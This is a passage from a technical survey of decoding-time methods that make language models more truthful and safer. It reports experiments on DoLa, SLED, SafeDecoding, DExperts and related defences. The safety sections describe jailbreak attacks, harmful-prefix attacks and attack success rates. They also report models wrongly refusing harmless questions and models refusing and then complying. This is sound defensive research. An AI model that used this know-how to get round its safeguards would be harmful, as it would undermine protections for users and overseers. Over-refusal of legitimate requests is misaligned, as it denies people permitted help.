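| TruthfulQA MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
| Written answers both true and informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia part | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
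| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the score used. MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 rose clearly only for the smallest model. The test has 817 questions, so the MC1 gain of 0.3 points at 65B is two or three questions and the loss of 1.2 points at 33B is about ten. Either could easily be chance. The MC2 gains also depend on how the answers are scored. When Chuang and colleagues applied the final softmax, the 7B model scored 52.2 instead of 63.8, which halves its gain.

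On written answers, which are closer to what a user would see, DoLa raised the share that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 points at every model size. Part of the gain came from answering more often. With ordinary decoding, the 33B model replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, a reply the judge counts as true but uninformative. With DoLa, the rate fell to 8.2%. The share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the share that were both true and informative rose by 17 points. Among informative answers alone, the share that were true rose much less, from 46% to 53%. At 7B, where the model rarely declined to answer, that share rose from 28% to 42%.

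The 33B model's answers to two questions illustrate the trade-off. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, it gave July 4, 1776 with ordinary decoding and the correct date, August 2, with DoLa. Asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it wrote that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

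Each comparison keeps the model and questions fixed, so a difference well beyond chance can be attributed to the method, but this doesn't show that other models would benefit. Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, from 41.0% to 22.2% on the news part of FACTOR, worse than picking one of the four continuations at random. They suggest that small models store too little factual knowledge for their layers to differ usefully. On MPT-7B, a larger model from another family, DoLa raised the share of true and informative answers from 26.6% to 46.0%. More recent chat models have benefited less. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tried seven layer settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all scored below greedy decoding on TruthfulQA.

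Chuang and colleagues also tuned the layer range for each test, dividing each model's layers into two to four ranges and picking the best on validation data. The highest range worked best on TruthfulQA at every model size, and the lowest worked best on FACTOR and GSM8K. They chose the range on different questions from the ones they scored; on TruthfulQA, for instance, they used each half to choose the range for the other half. But someone running a general chatbot doesn't know which kind of question will come next. The choice seems to matter little for some results. Allowing all the even-numbered layers gave the 7B model an MC1 of 32.0, almost the same as the tuned range. Picking a layer at random was much worse, and lowered the 13B model's accuracy on the news part of FACTOR from 61.1% to 53.8%.

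Chuang and colleagues also compared DoLa with original contrastive decoding, using LLaMA-7B as the small model. Contrastive decoding scored higher than DoLa on MC1 with the 33B model (33.0 against 30.5) but lower with the 13B and 65B models. In written answers, it made the 33B model decline to comment 62.7% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because the prompt suggests that reply and the larger model follows instructions better than the small one, so subtracting the small model's predictions makes the reply more likely.

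On mathematics, contrastive decoding lowered the 65B model's accuracy from 51.2% to 44.0%, while DoLa raised it to 54.0%. O'Brien and Lewis had raised accuracy at this size with a milder form of contrastive decoding, so the difference may be due more to the settings than to the source of the reference predictions. Chuang and colleagues did try smaller reference models, but most of these at best matched ordinary decoding.

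### A reference trained to be wrong

Instead of relying on an early layer, one can build a reference that really does make more false statements. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, call this Induce-then-Contrast. They fine-tuned a copy of a Llama 2 model on 10,000 questions paired with false answers, so that it kept its grammar and general knowledge but made up more facts. During generation, each token that passes a plausibility cut gets the score

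β × log p(original model) − log p(false model)

A larger β gives the original model more weight, which weakens the contrast. At β = 1, the formula is DoLa's with the false model in place of the early layer.

On TruthfulQA, the method raised Llama2-7B-Chat's MC1 from 37.62 to 46.32, its MC2 from 54.60 to 69.08 and its MC3 from 28.12 to 41.25. Mistral-7B-Instruct's MC1 rose more, from 39.09 to 58.53. The false 7B model also worked as a reference for Llama2-70B-Chat, whose MC1 rose from 37.70 to 51.04.

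The most useful part of this work is a set of runs that kept the main model, Llama2-7B-Chat, and changed only the reference:

| Reference | MC1 |
|---|---|
| None | 37.62 |
| The same model, with a prompt asking for false information | 37.87 |
| The Llama 2 base model, before chat training | 41.79 |
| A 1.3B model trained on false answers | 43.01 |
| A 7B model trained on false answers | 46.32 |

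Prompting for falsehoods barely changed MC1, though it raised MC3 by almost six points. Training the reference on false answers worked much better, even with a far smaller model. The amount of training text also mattered. Training on 1,000 invented false answers gave an MC1 of only 39.12, and 294 real errors that people had found in the model's own output did about as well. These results support the theoretical point that the reference has to differ from the model in the right direction. But the tuned references may also have learned what a typical false answer looks like in a question-and-answer test. References trained on false summaries instead of answers gave a lower MC2, 63.67 against 69.08. Zhang, Cui and colleagues checked that the training data shared no run of ten words with TruthfulQA, which rules out direct copying but not a similarity of style.

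The gain was smaller when the model wrote longer text. On FActScore, which divides a generated biography into single facts and checks each against a source, the method raised Llama2-7B-Chat's score from 63.8% to 66.3%. The score covers a minority of the requests, because the model wrote only 36.1% of the requested biographies, slightly fewer than the 37.5% without the method. In one case, the method corrected the birth year of the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov from 1904 to 1900. Reversing the contrast produced fluent fiction about a boy from a Siberian village whose friends called him "Professor".

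Zhang, Cui and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the main model itself on 3,500 factual biographies, instead of using fine-tuning only to make the reference model. The share of correct facts fell from 63.8% to 28.7%. The model answered 99.5% of the requests, including many about people of whom it presumably knew very little. Their explanation is that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The result is a good reason to prefer subtracting the predictions of a model fine-tuned on false statements over this simple kind of training, but not over training methods that also reward a model for declining to answer.

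A successor, *DHI* (2026), trains the reference on factual datasets instead of false examples, using an altered loss function to induce the errors.

### Staying faithful to a document

Models sometimes make false statements because they ignore a document they are given. *Trusting Your Evidence* addresses this with context-aware decoding, in which the reference is the same model run without the document. In the paper's opening example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two", as its older training data would suggest.

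In a made-up example, the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5 and "Three" 0.3 when it has the document, and 0.8 and 0.1 when it doesn't. At a strength of 1, the formula squares each word's probability with the document and divides the result by its probability without the document. "Two" gets 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, and "Three" gets 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. After rescaling, "Three" has 74% of the two words' combined probability, up from 38%.

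The experiments covered eight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. The strength of the logit adjustment was 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tasks where the document contradicts what the model learned in training. An automatic measure of factual consistency rose for every model on both sets of news summaries. For LLaMA-30B, it rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set and from 47.7 to 66.4 on the other.

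The largest effects were on NQ-Swap, a test that replaces the answer in a document with a random name of the same kind and counts the replacement as correct. LLaMA-30B went from 9.6% to 37.7%. A higher score means the model more often repeated false statements from the document. The method makes a model follow its source, which leads to true answers only if the source is true. FLAN-T5 models, trained to follow instructions, gained much less. The 11-billion-parameter version went from 73.0% to 77.1%, while its accuracy on the original documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

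*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) weakens the model instead of removing the document. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier in the text, and some of them, called retrieval heads, mostly copy words from it. Retrieval heads can be found by hiding a sentence in a long text, asking the model about it, and counting how often each head copies the right words. DeCoRe sets the output of the heads that do this most often to zero and uses the resulting predictions as the reference in the formula with the leading factor.

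The strength of DeCoRe's contrast changes from token to token. It equals the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 the strength is 0.94, and for 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. The contrast therefore has little effect on easy tokens, but it also hardly corrects mistakes about which the model is certain.

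On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the factual consistency of summaries from 47.61 to 66.10 and accuracy on NQ-Swap from 60.62% to 66.08%. On MemoTrap, which asks the model to give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than early", accuracy rose from 65.86% to 74.14%. The method had little or no effect when the model answered questions without a document. Accuracy went from 56.58% to 56.40% on TriviaQA and from 26.64% to 26.88% on PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects. Gema and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads probably do not play a primary role in recalling facts.

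In the developers' experiments, DeCoRe raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's multiple-choice score (MC1) on TruthfulQA from 49.57 to 53.98, but the share of its written answers to the same questions that were both true and informative fell from 66.46% to 49.11%. The share of true answers hardly changed, but far fewer were informative. The multiple-choice score could not have revealed this drop because the model cannot give an evasive answer in that format.

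### Using all the layers

*SLED* (Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) is meant to make layer contrasts less drastic. It compares the last layer with every earlier one and uses the results to adjust the original logits, whereas DoLa replaces them with a log ratio.

If training were to correct an early layer's prediction, it would raise the logit of the right token and lower those of the others in proportion to their probabilities. SLED takes the actual change in logits between an early layer and the last one, and measures how closely it points in the direction that training would take if a given token were right. Tokens with a close match get a high weight. Averaging over the layers, with clearer matches counting for more, gives each token an estimated probability m of being right. At a temperature of 1, the adjustment is then

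new logit = old logit + α × (m − p)

where p is the token's original probability and α the strength. Since m and p both lie between 0 and 1, no logit can move by more than α. SLED makes this adjustment only for the most probable tokens, typically 5 to 50, and rules out the rest. In the Washington example, suppose m is 0.2 for Seattle and 0.7 for Olympia. At α = 2, Seattle's logit falls by 0.6 and Olympia's rises by 0.6. Olympia's share of the probability the two have between them rises from 44% to 73%, compared with 81% under DoLa.

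SLED relies on the last layer being closer to the truth than the earlier ones. Zhang, Juan and colleagues checked this on 200 true statements with three Llama 2 models, and it held on average. But the method matters most on questions that a model gets wrong, and an average over true statements gives little evidence about those.

The improvements were modest but unusually consistent. MC1 rose by 0.5 to 3.8 points and FACTOR accuracy by 2 to 9 points in all 14 models tested, which came from four families and had 2 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MC1 rose from 38.92 to 42.23 and FACTOR accuracy from 59.49 to 67.17. The written answers of the six Llama 2 models improved by 10 to 29 points on the combined measure of truth and informativeness, partly because the models less often declined to comment. On GSM8K, none of the six gained more than one point.

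SLED also beat DoLa on most of these scores, but in that comparison DoLa used all the earlier layers instead of a tuned range, and ran without its repetition penalty on the reasoning tests. With these settings, DoLa lowered the Llama 2 70B base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.33% to 43.37%. SLED's consistent gains over ordinary decoding are better evidence for it than its lead over this version of DoLa.

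Later methods make more use of how predictions change from layer to layer. In *DeLTa*, He, Takase and colleagues (2025) fit a linear regression to the logits across layers and use it to adjust the next-token probabilities. This improved results by up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. Some errors seem impossible to fix with any such adjustment. In an example from *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), a model is asked whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. With both greedy decoding and SLED, it correctly wrote that the event is for athletes with disabilities, but left out the fact that Blue has a disability and concluded that he could not compete.

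### Choosing an answer and writing one

The largest recent gains come from *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026), which argues that no fixed contrast between layers can be right for every question. In one example, the true answer to a question about a birthplace is "Vestfold". The model favours it in the earliest layers, but later layers replace it with "Oslo". DoLa would make this error worse. If the last layer gave Oslo a probability of 0.5 and Vestfold 0.3, and the early layer gave them 0.1 and 0.5, the ratios of last layer to early layer would be 5 and 0.6. Oslo's share of the two answers' combined probability would rise from 63% to 89%.

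TRACE takes a list of possible answers and computes how strongly each layer favours each one. It then measures how many independent patterns these scores contain. The measure equals 1 if all the layers follow the same pattern, differing only in strength or direction. In that case, TRACE either mixes the final scores with a summary of the other layers, possibly with a negative weight, or returns to an earlier layer. The choice depends on a number computed once from the model's weights.

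If the measure is well above 1 and the last layer is sufficiently uncertain, TRACE adopts the ranking of the layer that most clearly favors one answer. Mixing scores isn't always enough. Suppose one set of scores for three answers is 3, 2, 1 and another is 2, 3, 1. No mixture with weights that add up to 1 can put the third answer on top, even if one weight is negative. If the third answer is right and a different layer ranks it first, only a rule that can switch to that layer will choose it.

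TRACE improved all 45 combinations of 15 models and three benchmarks, using the same settings throughout. MC1 rose by 12.26 points on average and by 47.20 in the best case. This is much stronger evidence of generality than DoLa's results on four models from one family, and using the same settings avoids the problem of tuning the method for each test. But TRACE chooses among supplied answers and does not change the probabilities while a model writes, so these gains do not show that it makes free text more accurate. A program could have the model write several answers and use TRACE to choose one, but that would need its own test.

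*Integrative Decoding* (2024) samples several answers from the model and uses them to write a new one. It puts each answer into its own copy of the prompt, combines the predictions from all the copies to choose the next token, and adds that token to every copy. This makes tokens that fit many of the sampled answers more likely. The idea is that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned well, while what it makes up varies between samples.

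Across six models, the combined score for true and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose by 3.7 to 11.2 points. Accuracy in biographies rose by 1.1 to 15.4 points, and a score for long factual answers rose by 1.6 to 8.5 points. These scores all measure text that the models wrote themselves, so they are more relevant to ordinary use than a multiple-choice score. The method does not correct a misconception that a model repeats in every sample, and may reinforce it.

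## The developers' experiments on safety

Safety is in one respect an easier target than factuality, because most chat models refuse in a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", while false statements take many forms. Changing the first one or two tokens can therefore redirect the whole answer, and most safety methods rely on this. The earliest method instead aimed to keep abusive language out of ordinary text.

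### DExperts and toxic language

In 2021 most language models simply continued whatever text they received, and even a harmless opening could lead to insults or threats. To prevent this, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, trained two helper models on online comments that human raters had labelled. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had marked as toxic, and the expert from about 1.4 million that no rater had marked. Both were copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. During generation they read the same text as the main model, and the method adds the difference between their logits:

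z + α × (z_expert − z_anti-expert)

The method multiplies each token's probability by (p_expert / p_anti-expert)^α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and the anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his". Suppose the main model gives the two words equal probability. If the expert gives "her" half the probability that the anti-expert does, and both give "his" the same probability, then at α = 2 the weight of "her" falls to a quarter of its original value. Its share of the two words' combined probability drops from 50% to 20%.

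Steering is limited to tokens that pass a top-p cutoff on the main model's own probabilities. The expert mainly cancels out style. Both helper models write like online commenters, so subtracting the expert's logits from the other helper's removes most of that style and leaves the toxicity.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, for up to 20 tokens, and scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They compared DExperts with several alternatives, including GeDi, an earlier method that also changes token probabilities:

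| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| The expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on the least toxic web pages | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts with the main model as expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Used alone, the expert generated text barely less toxic than GPT-2's, so the improvement came from the contrast. Leaving the expert out made the text much less fluent.

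Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and rated the two equally fluent. The two measures differ partly because the automatic one counts the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters compared single pairs of continuations, and most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless. The classifier is also known to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, so a method can improve its score by avoiding such mentions.

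With only about 650 toxic comments, the method did roughly as well as GeDi. It also reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1% on a version of GPT-3 whose interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the helpers with models trained on positive and negative film reviews. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94%. On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, the share reached 36%, but only 4% when they used the negative anti-expert alone. Steering away from negative text evidently doesn't guarantee positive text. They also warn that someone could use such methods to produce hateful text, since a negative α reverses the direction of steering.

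### SafeDecoding

After developers trained chat models to refuse harmful requests, users began to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around this training. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the token probabilities of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, during such an attack. "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin refusals, still ranked near the top. They therefore set out to raise the probabilities of tokens that were already among the model's plausible candidates.

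The method has four steps:

1. Train a safety expert. Xu and colleagues wrote 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on these, at most 72 examples, took under a minute. They used the model's own refusals because outside training data can change which tokens the copy prefers at the start of an answer, leaving the two models with few sensible candidates in common.
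2. Find the candidate tokens. The program lists each model's most probable tokens and extends both lists equally until they share at least five. Only the shared tokens remain.
3. Compute a new score for each candidate from its probability p under the original model and its probability under the expert: P = p + α × (p_expert − p), with α = 3.
4. Do this for the first two tokens only, then let the original model continue alone. The experiments on timing explain why so few tokens can be enough.

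Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and the expert gives it 0.10, while "I" has 0.05 and 0.70. The new scores are

- "Sure": 0.80 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.80) = −1.3
- "I": 0.05 + 3 × (0.70 − 0.05) = 2.0

The answer then begins with "I", most likely as the start of "I cannot". If the two models give a token the same probability, its score is that probability, whatever α is.

A probability cannot be −1.3, and Xu and colleagues say only that they normalise the scores to add up to 1. Dividing by the total would leave "Sure" negative. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) mentions softmax as one way to normalise, which would give "Sure" 4% and "I" 96% if these were the only candidates. The method of normalising makes no difference to greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues mostly used, because softmax keeps the order of the scores. It would matter for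 sampling. If both models gave one candidate a probability of 0.9 and four others 0.025 each, softmax would cut the first candidate's probability to about 37%, even though the models agreed.

An advantage of working with probabilities instead of logits is that SafeDecoding's formula responds to large differences in probability and almost ignores large ratios between small probabilities. Such ratios caused the trouble with "Net-Message" in contrastive decoding. If a stray token has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.01 under the expert, adding three times the difference between the log-probabilities would multiply its weight by a million, to 100, close to the 137 that "I" would get by the same rule. SafeDecoding gives the stray token a score of 0.03.

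Xu and colleagues tested five models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows attack success rates without and with SafeDecoding for four of their six attacks:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% → 4% | 88% → 0% | 88% → 4% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 2 | 32% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 18% → 4% | 10% → 0% |
| Guanaco | 98% → 18% | 98% → 10% | 72% → 6% | 100% → 2% |
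| Falcon | 90% → 8% | 82% → 0% | 72% → 12% | 96% → 0% |
| Dolphin | 96% → 24% | 98% → 40% | 82% → 64% | 100% → 100% |

The first three attacks used 50 harmful requests each, so 4% is two answers, and the true rate could be as high as about 6% even when the measured rate is zero. The improvement on Vicuna is far too large to be due to chance. On the other two attacks, Vicuna's rates fell from 83% to 9% and from 40% to 5%.

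The exception is Dolphin, whose developer had deliberately left out safety training. Xu and colleagues had to instruct it to refuse before they could collect any refusals for the expert model. With SafeDecoding, Dolphin still complied with 66% of plainly worded harmful requests, down from 90%. The method amplifies a model's existing tendency to refuse, so it does less for a model that lacks one. For the first three attacks, the figures with SafeDecoding come from prompts made for Llama 2, so they may not be directly comparable with the figures without it.

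The effect on ordinary answers was small. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to everyday requests from 1 to 10, Vicuna went from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. The Vicuna expert alone scored only 3.46 because it refused many harmless requests. It also resisted the attacks slightly less well than the combination. The combination keeps most of the quality because the original model influences the first two tokens and generates all the rest.

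MT-Bench is a weak test for over-refusal, though, because few of its questions sound dangerous. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested SafeDecoding on harmless questions from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as those about sensitive but legitimate subjects. According to a language-model judge, Llama 2 wrongly refused 20.0% of them without SafeDecoding and 28.4% with it. The share of answers containing a refusal phrase rose much more, from 26.8% to 65.6%, so more than a third of the answers with SafeDecoding contained such a phrase but still answered the question, according to the judge.

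The formula helps to explain the extra refusals, because an α above 1 makes the combination more cautious than the expert. Suppose that for a harmless question the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "I" 0.05, and the slightly more cautious expert gives them 0.60 and 0.25. Either model alone would start with "Sure". At α = 3 the scores are 0.20 for "Sure" and 0.65 for "I", so the combination starts with "I" and probably refuses.

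In 31 of 250 responses, the model failed in the opposite way, first refusing and then complying. Xu and colleagues measured attack success by looking for phrases such as "Sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI" anywhere in the answer, so these answers count as successful defences. They also had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 (harmless) to 5. On Guanaco, the success rate of DeepInception fell from 100% to 2%, but the average harm rating only fell from 4.34 to 2.54. On Vicuna, the two measures agreed much better, with harm ratings of 1.08 to 1.22 for the four attacks in the table.

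### Contrasting two prompts

Methods that contrast two prompts, such as ROSE, need only one model and no training. However, their results depend on the wording of the "reverse" prompt, whose logits they subtract.

*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, which uses trained prompts instead of worded ones. These soft prompts are lists of numbers that replace word representations at the model's input and that training can adjust directly. The safeguarding prompt starts from an ordinary safety instruction, and the adversarial prompt starts from its opposite. For the training data, ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, and an uncensored Llama 2 model answered each of them under three prompts, giving 600 examples. Training makes refusals of harmful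 requests more likely under the safeguarding prompt and less likely under the adversarial one. It also adjusts both prompts so that the model answers harmless requests normally. The training takes a few minutes and doesn't change the model.

During generation the method computes

z_safeguarding − α × z_adversarial

with α = 0.5 in the experiments that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, a longer version of the same work. This is the plain subtraction formula, whose flattening of the probabilities matters less here because they used greedy decoding.

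The main experiment covered seven models and 500 harmful requests from five sources. ChatGPT judged whether each answer was harmful, which is a more direct measure than a count of refusal phrases. The table shows the share of harmless answers for some of the models and the average for all seven. The middle column is a contrast with a hand-written opposite prompt, a design much like ROSE:

| Model | Safety prompt only | Hand-written contrast | Trained contrast |
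|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-7B | 41.6% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 50.4% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Average of seven | 71.4% | 84.4% | 92.4% |

Hand-written prompts gave more than half of the total gain, and training the prompts added nothing on Vicuna. The method helped most on models with little safety training. Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models already gave harmless answers to 98–100% of the requests, so these tests could not show whether the method improves them. Jailbreak tests left more room for improvement. On Mistral, the method cut the success rates of two jailbreaks from 78% to 23% and from 41% to 2%.

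Both prompts contributed, but the safeguarding prompt contributed more. On one set of requests, the uncensored Llama 2 model gave harmless answers 96% of the time with both trained prompts. This fell to 92% when no prompt was used in place of the adversarial one, and to 18% when no prompt was used in place of the safeguarding one. The result resembles that for film reviews in DExperts. Subtracting a harmful reference has little effect unless the logits it is subtracted from already favor refusal.

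Zhang and colleagues also ran SafeDecoding on the uncensored Llama 2 model. With SafeDecoding, the model gave harmless answers to 80%, 79% and 69% of three sets of requests, compared with 96%, 93% and 95% with their own method. They attribute the gap to SafeDecoding's safety expert, which inherits the weakness of the model that supplied its training examples. The result fits what happened with Dolphin, but it deserves some caution because Zhang and colleagues developed one of the methods being compared.

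Performance on other tasks changed little on average for three models, but the tests used only 100 general instructions and 100 factual questions. Guanaco's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 85% of the time, down from 92%. Neither test was designed to detect wrongful refusals.

The same idea can make a model refuse less. Self-CD, a method for reducing over-refusal, compares a model's predictions with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, then steers away from the tokens that the prompt favours. If the prompt makes "Sorry" more likely on a question about how to kill a computer process, Self-CD makes it less likely. The risk is that the prompt also makes "Sorry" more likely on requests that the model ought to refuse, so the method has to reduce unnecessary refusals without losing too many of the appropriate ones.

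### Borrowing safety from a small model

SafeDecoding needs an expert as large as the model it protects. A smaller expert takes less computing but may contain much less knowledge, which can make the protected model's answers less accurate as well as more cautious. Wang, Zhu and Cheng found this problem when they used a 1.1-billion-parameter model in SafeDecoding's formula to protect a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A high strength made the Llama model worse at mathematics, while a low strength gave too little protection.

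Wang, Zhu and Cheng wanted to transfer the ability to stop and refuse partway through an answer. Many chat models refuse only at the start, so if someone supplies a harmful opening, the model tends to continue it. Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse later in the answer, and the researchers gave this training only to the small model.

Their method, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, uses the amount of agreement between the models to decide how much to steer. The small model drafts three tokens ahead, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all three positions at once. The program keeps a drafted token if it matches the choice of the combined distribution. After every seven tokens, it works out what share of them came from accepted drafts. This share, the match ratio, tends to be high for harmless requests, where both models want to answer, and low when only the small one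 wants to refuse. The program then chooses one of two modes:

- High match ratio: it uses SafeDecoding's formula with a low strength, 0.3 for Llama 2, on tokens that both models rate highly. If none of the large model's top few tokens are in that set, it uses the large model's list instead.
- Low match ratio: it raises the strength to 0.8 and accepts tokens from either model's list, so a refusal remains possible even if the large model ranks it far down.

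The threshold starts at 0.6. If the program accepts three drafts out of seven, the ratio is 0.43, which is below the threshold, so the program switches to the safety mode. The pseudocode in the appendix reverses the two modes described in the main text, which seems to be a misprint. With the earlier probabilities for "Sure" and "I", a strength of 0.3 gives scores of 0.59 for "Sure" and 0.245 for "I", so the answer starts with "Sure". A strength of 0.8 gives 0.24 for "Sure" and 0.57 for "I", so it starts with "I". No score is negative, because at strengths up to 1 the formula is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities.

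The main test supplied the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. A language model judged the results, and the table gives the share of successful attacks for the three lengths:

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33%, 34%, 35% | 68%, 69%, 66% |
| SafeDecoding | 34%, 35%, 33% | 65%, 69%, 65% |
| Retraining the large model | 1%, 5%, 10% | 21%, 27%, 25% |
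| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 4%, 6%, 10% | 11%, 10%, 15% |

SafeDecoding had almost no effect. Its expert model had never learned to recover from a harmful opening, and its steering lasts for only two tokens. Transferring this ability from the small model worked about as well as training the large model directly for Llama 2, and better for Vicuna.

Against three ordinary jailbreaks on Vicuna, however, the new method let through 8% to 18% of attacks, compared with 0% to 4% for SafeDecoding. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect this is because the small model's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. On XSTest the new method did much better, raising Llama 2's wrongful refusals only from 20.0% to 20.8%.

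The small model's weakness at mathematics still partly carried over. Scores on GSM8K fell from 32.3 to 26.5 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and from 81.8 to 75.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Retraining Llama 3.1 for the same safety skill lowered its score much further, to 10.3.

*SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two small models, one with extra safety training and one without, and steers the large model according to the difference between their predictions. If neither small model can do a sum, their predictions for it should be similar, so in principle their lack of ability affects the large model less than a single small model's would. DExperts and proxy-tuning rest on the same reasoning. Using small models of about a billion parameters, Wang, Liu and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on several large models, with little loss of helpfulness.

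### Mixing models with different vocabularies

The need for a shared vocabulary rules out many useful pairs of models. For example, fine-tuning a model on medical or financial text often weakens its refusals, and the best available safety model may come from another family. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, June 2026) avoids this problem by using the tokens' text to translate between vocabularies.

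At each step, the program takes the safety model's 50 most probable tokens, turns each into text, and looks up that text in the main model's vocabulary. If the text is a single token there, its new probability before rescaling is

α × p_safety + (1 − α) × p_main

The formula is SafeDecoding's, rearranged, but with α = 0.5 it gives a plain average of the two models. The program drops any safety-model token whose text takes several tokens in the main model's vocabulary, which happened to about 12% of them when the models came from different families. It also drops every token outside the safety model's list of 50, so the main model can only use tokens from that list.

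With the earlier probabilities, averaging leaves "Sure" slightly more likely than "I" (0.45 and 0.375). AlignBeam therefore starts three answers, one from each of the three most probable tokens. It extends each by averaging, usually to six tokens, and the main model then finishes them alone. A small judge model picks the answer it rates least harmful.

Chawla and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to protect five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, the average share of answers with a refusal phrase rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. A specialised mathematics model lost 0.4 points of accuracy on school mathematics in a mode that used less computation, with one answer and no judge. That model needed 20 averaged tokens, because with only six it began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, the same fault Xu and colleagues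 found.

Wrongful refusals increased more. For Llama 3.1 8B without chat training, they rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests and from 10% to 26% on another. Chawla and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which did almost as well. They started every answer with a fixed sentence beginning "I cannot comply with that request" and let the model continue. The same model then refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests, against 94.4% with AlignBeam, and wrongly refused 23.7% and 29% of the two sets of harmless requests. Averaging therefore seems to make the model only slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than it is when it starts from a refusal.

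The developers also replaced the safety model with a version that had no chat or safety training. Refusals on AdvBench fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, still far above the original 17.5%. They credit the remaining gain to the search over several answers. Another possible reason is that this version already tended to refuse, since a larger Qwen base model refused 91.9% of the same requests on its own.

The method did little against WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts embed the harmful request in a story or other framing. Refusals rose from 19.5% to 21.0% on average. When Chawla and colleagues applied AlignBeam to the chat version of Llama 3.1, which has its own safety training, the share of harmless answers on this test fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. Evidently, a weaker safety model can make a safer model give more harmful answers.

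### Counting refusals, measuring harm and adapting the attack

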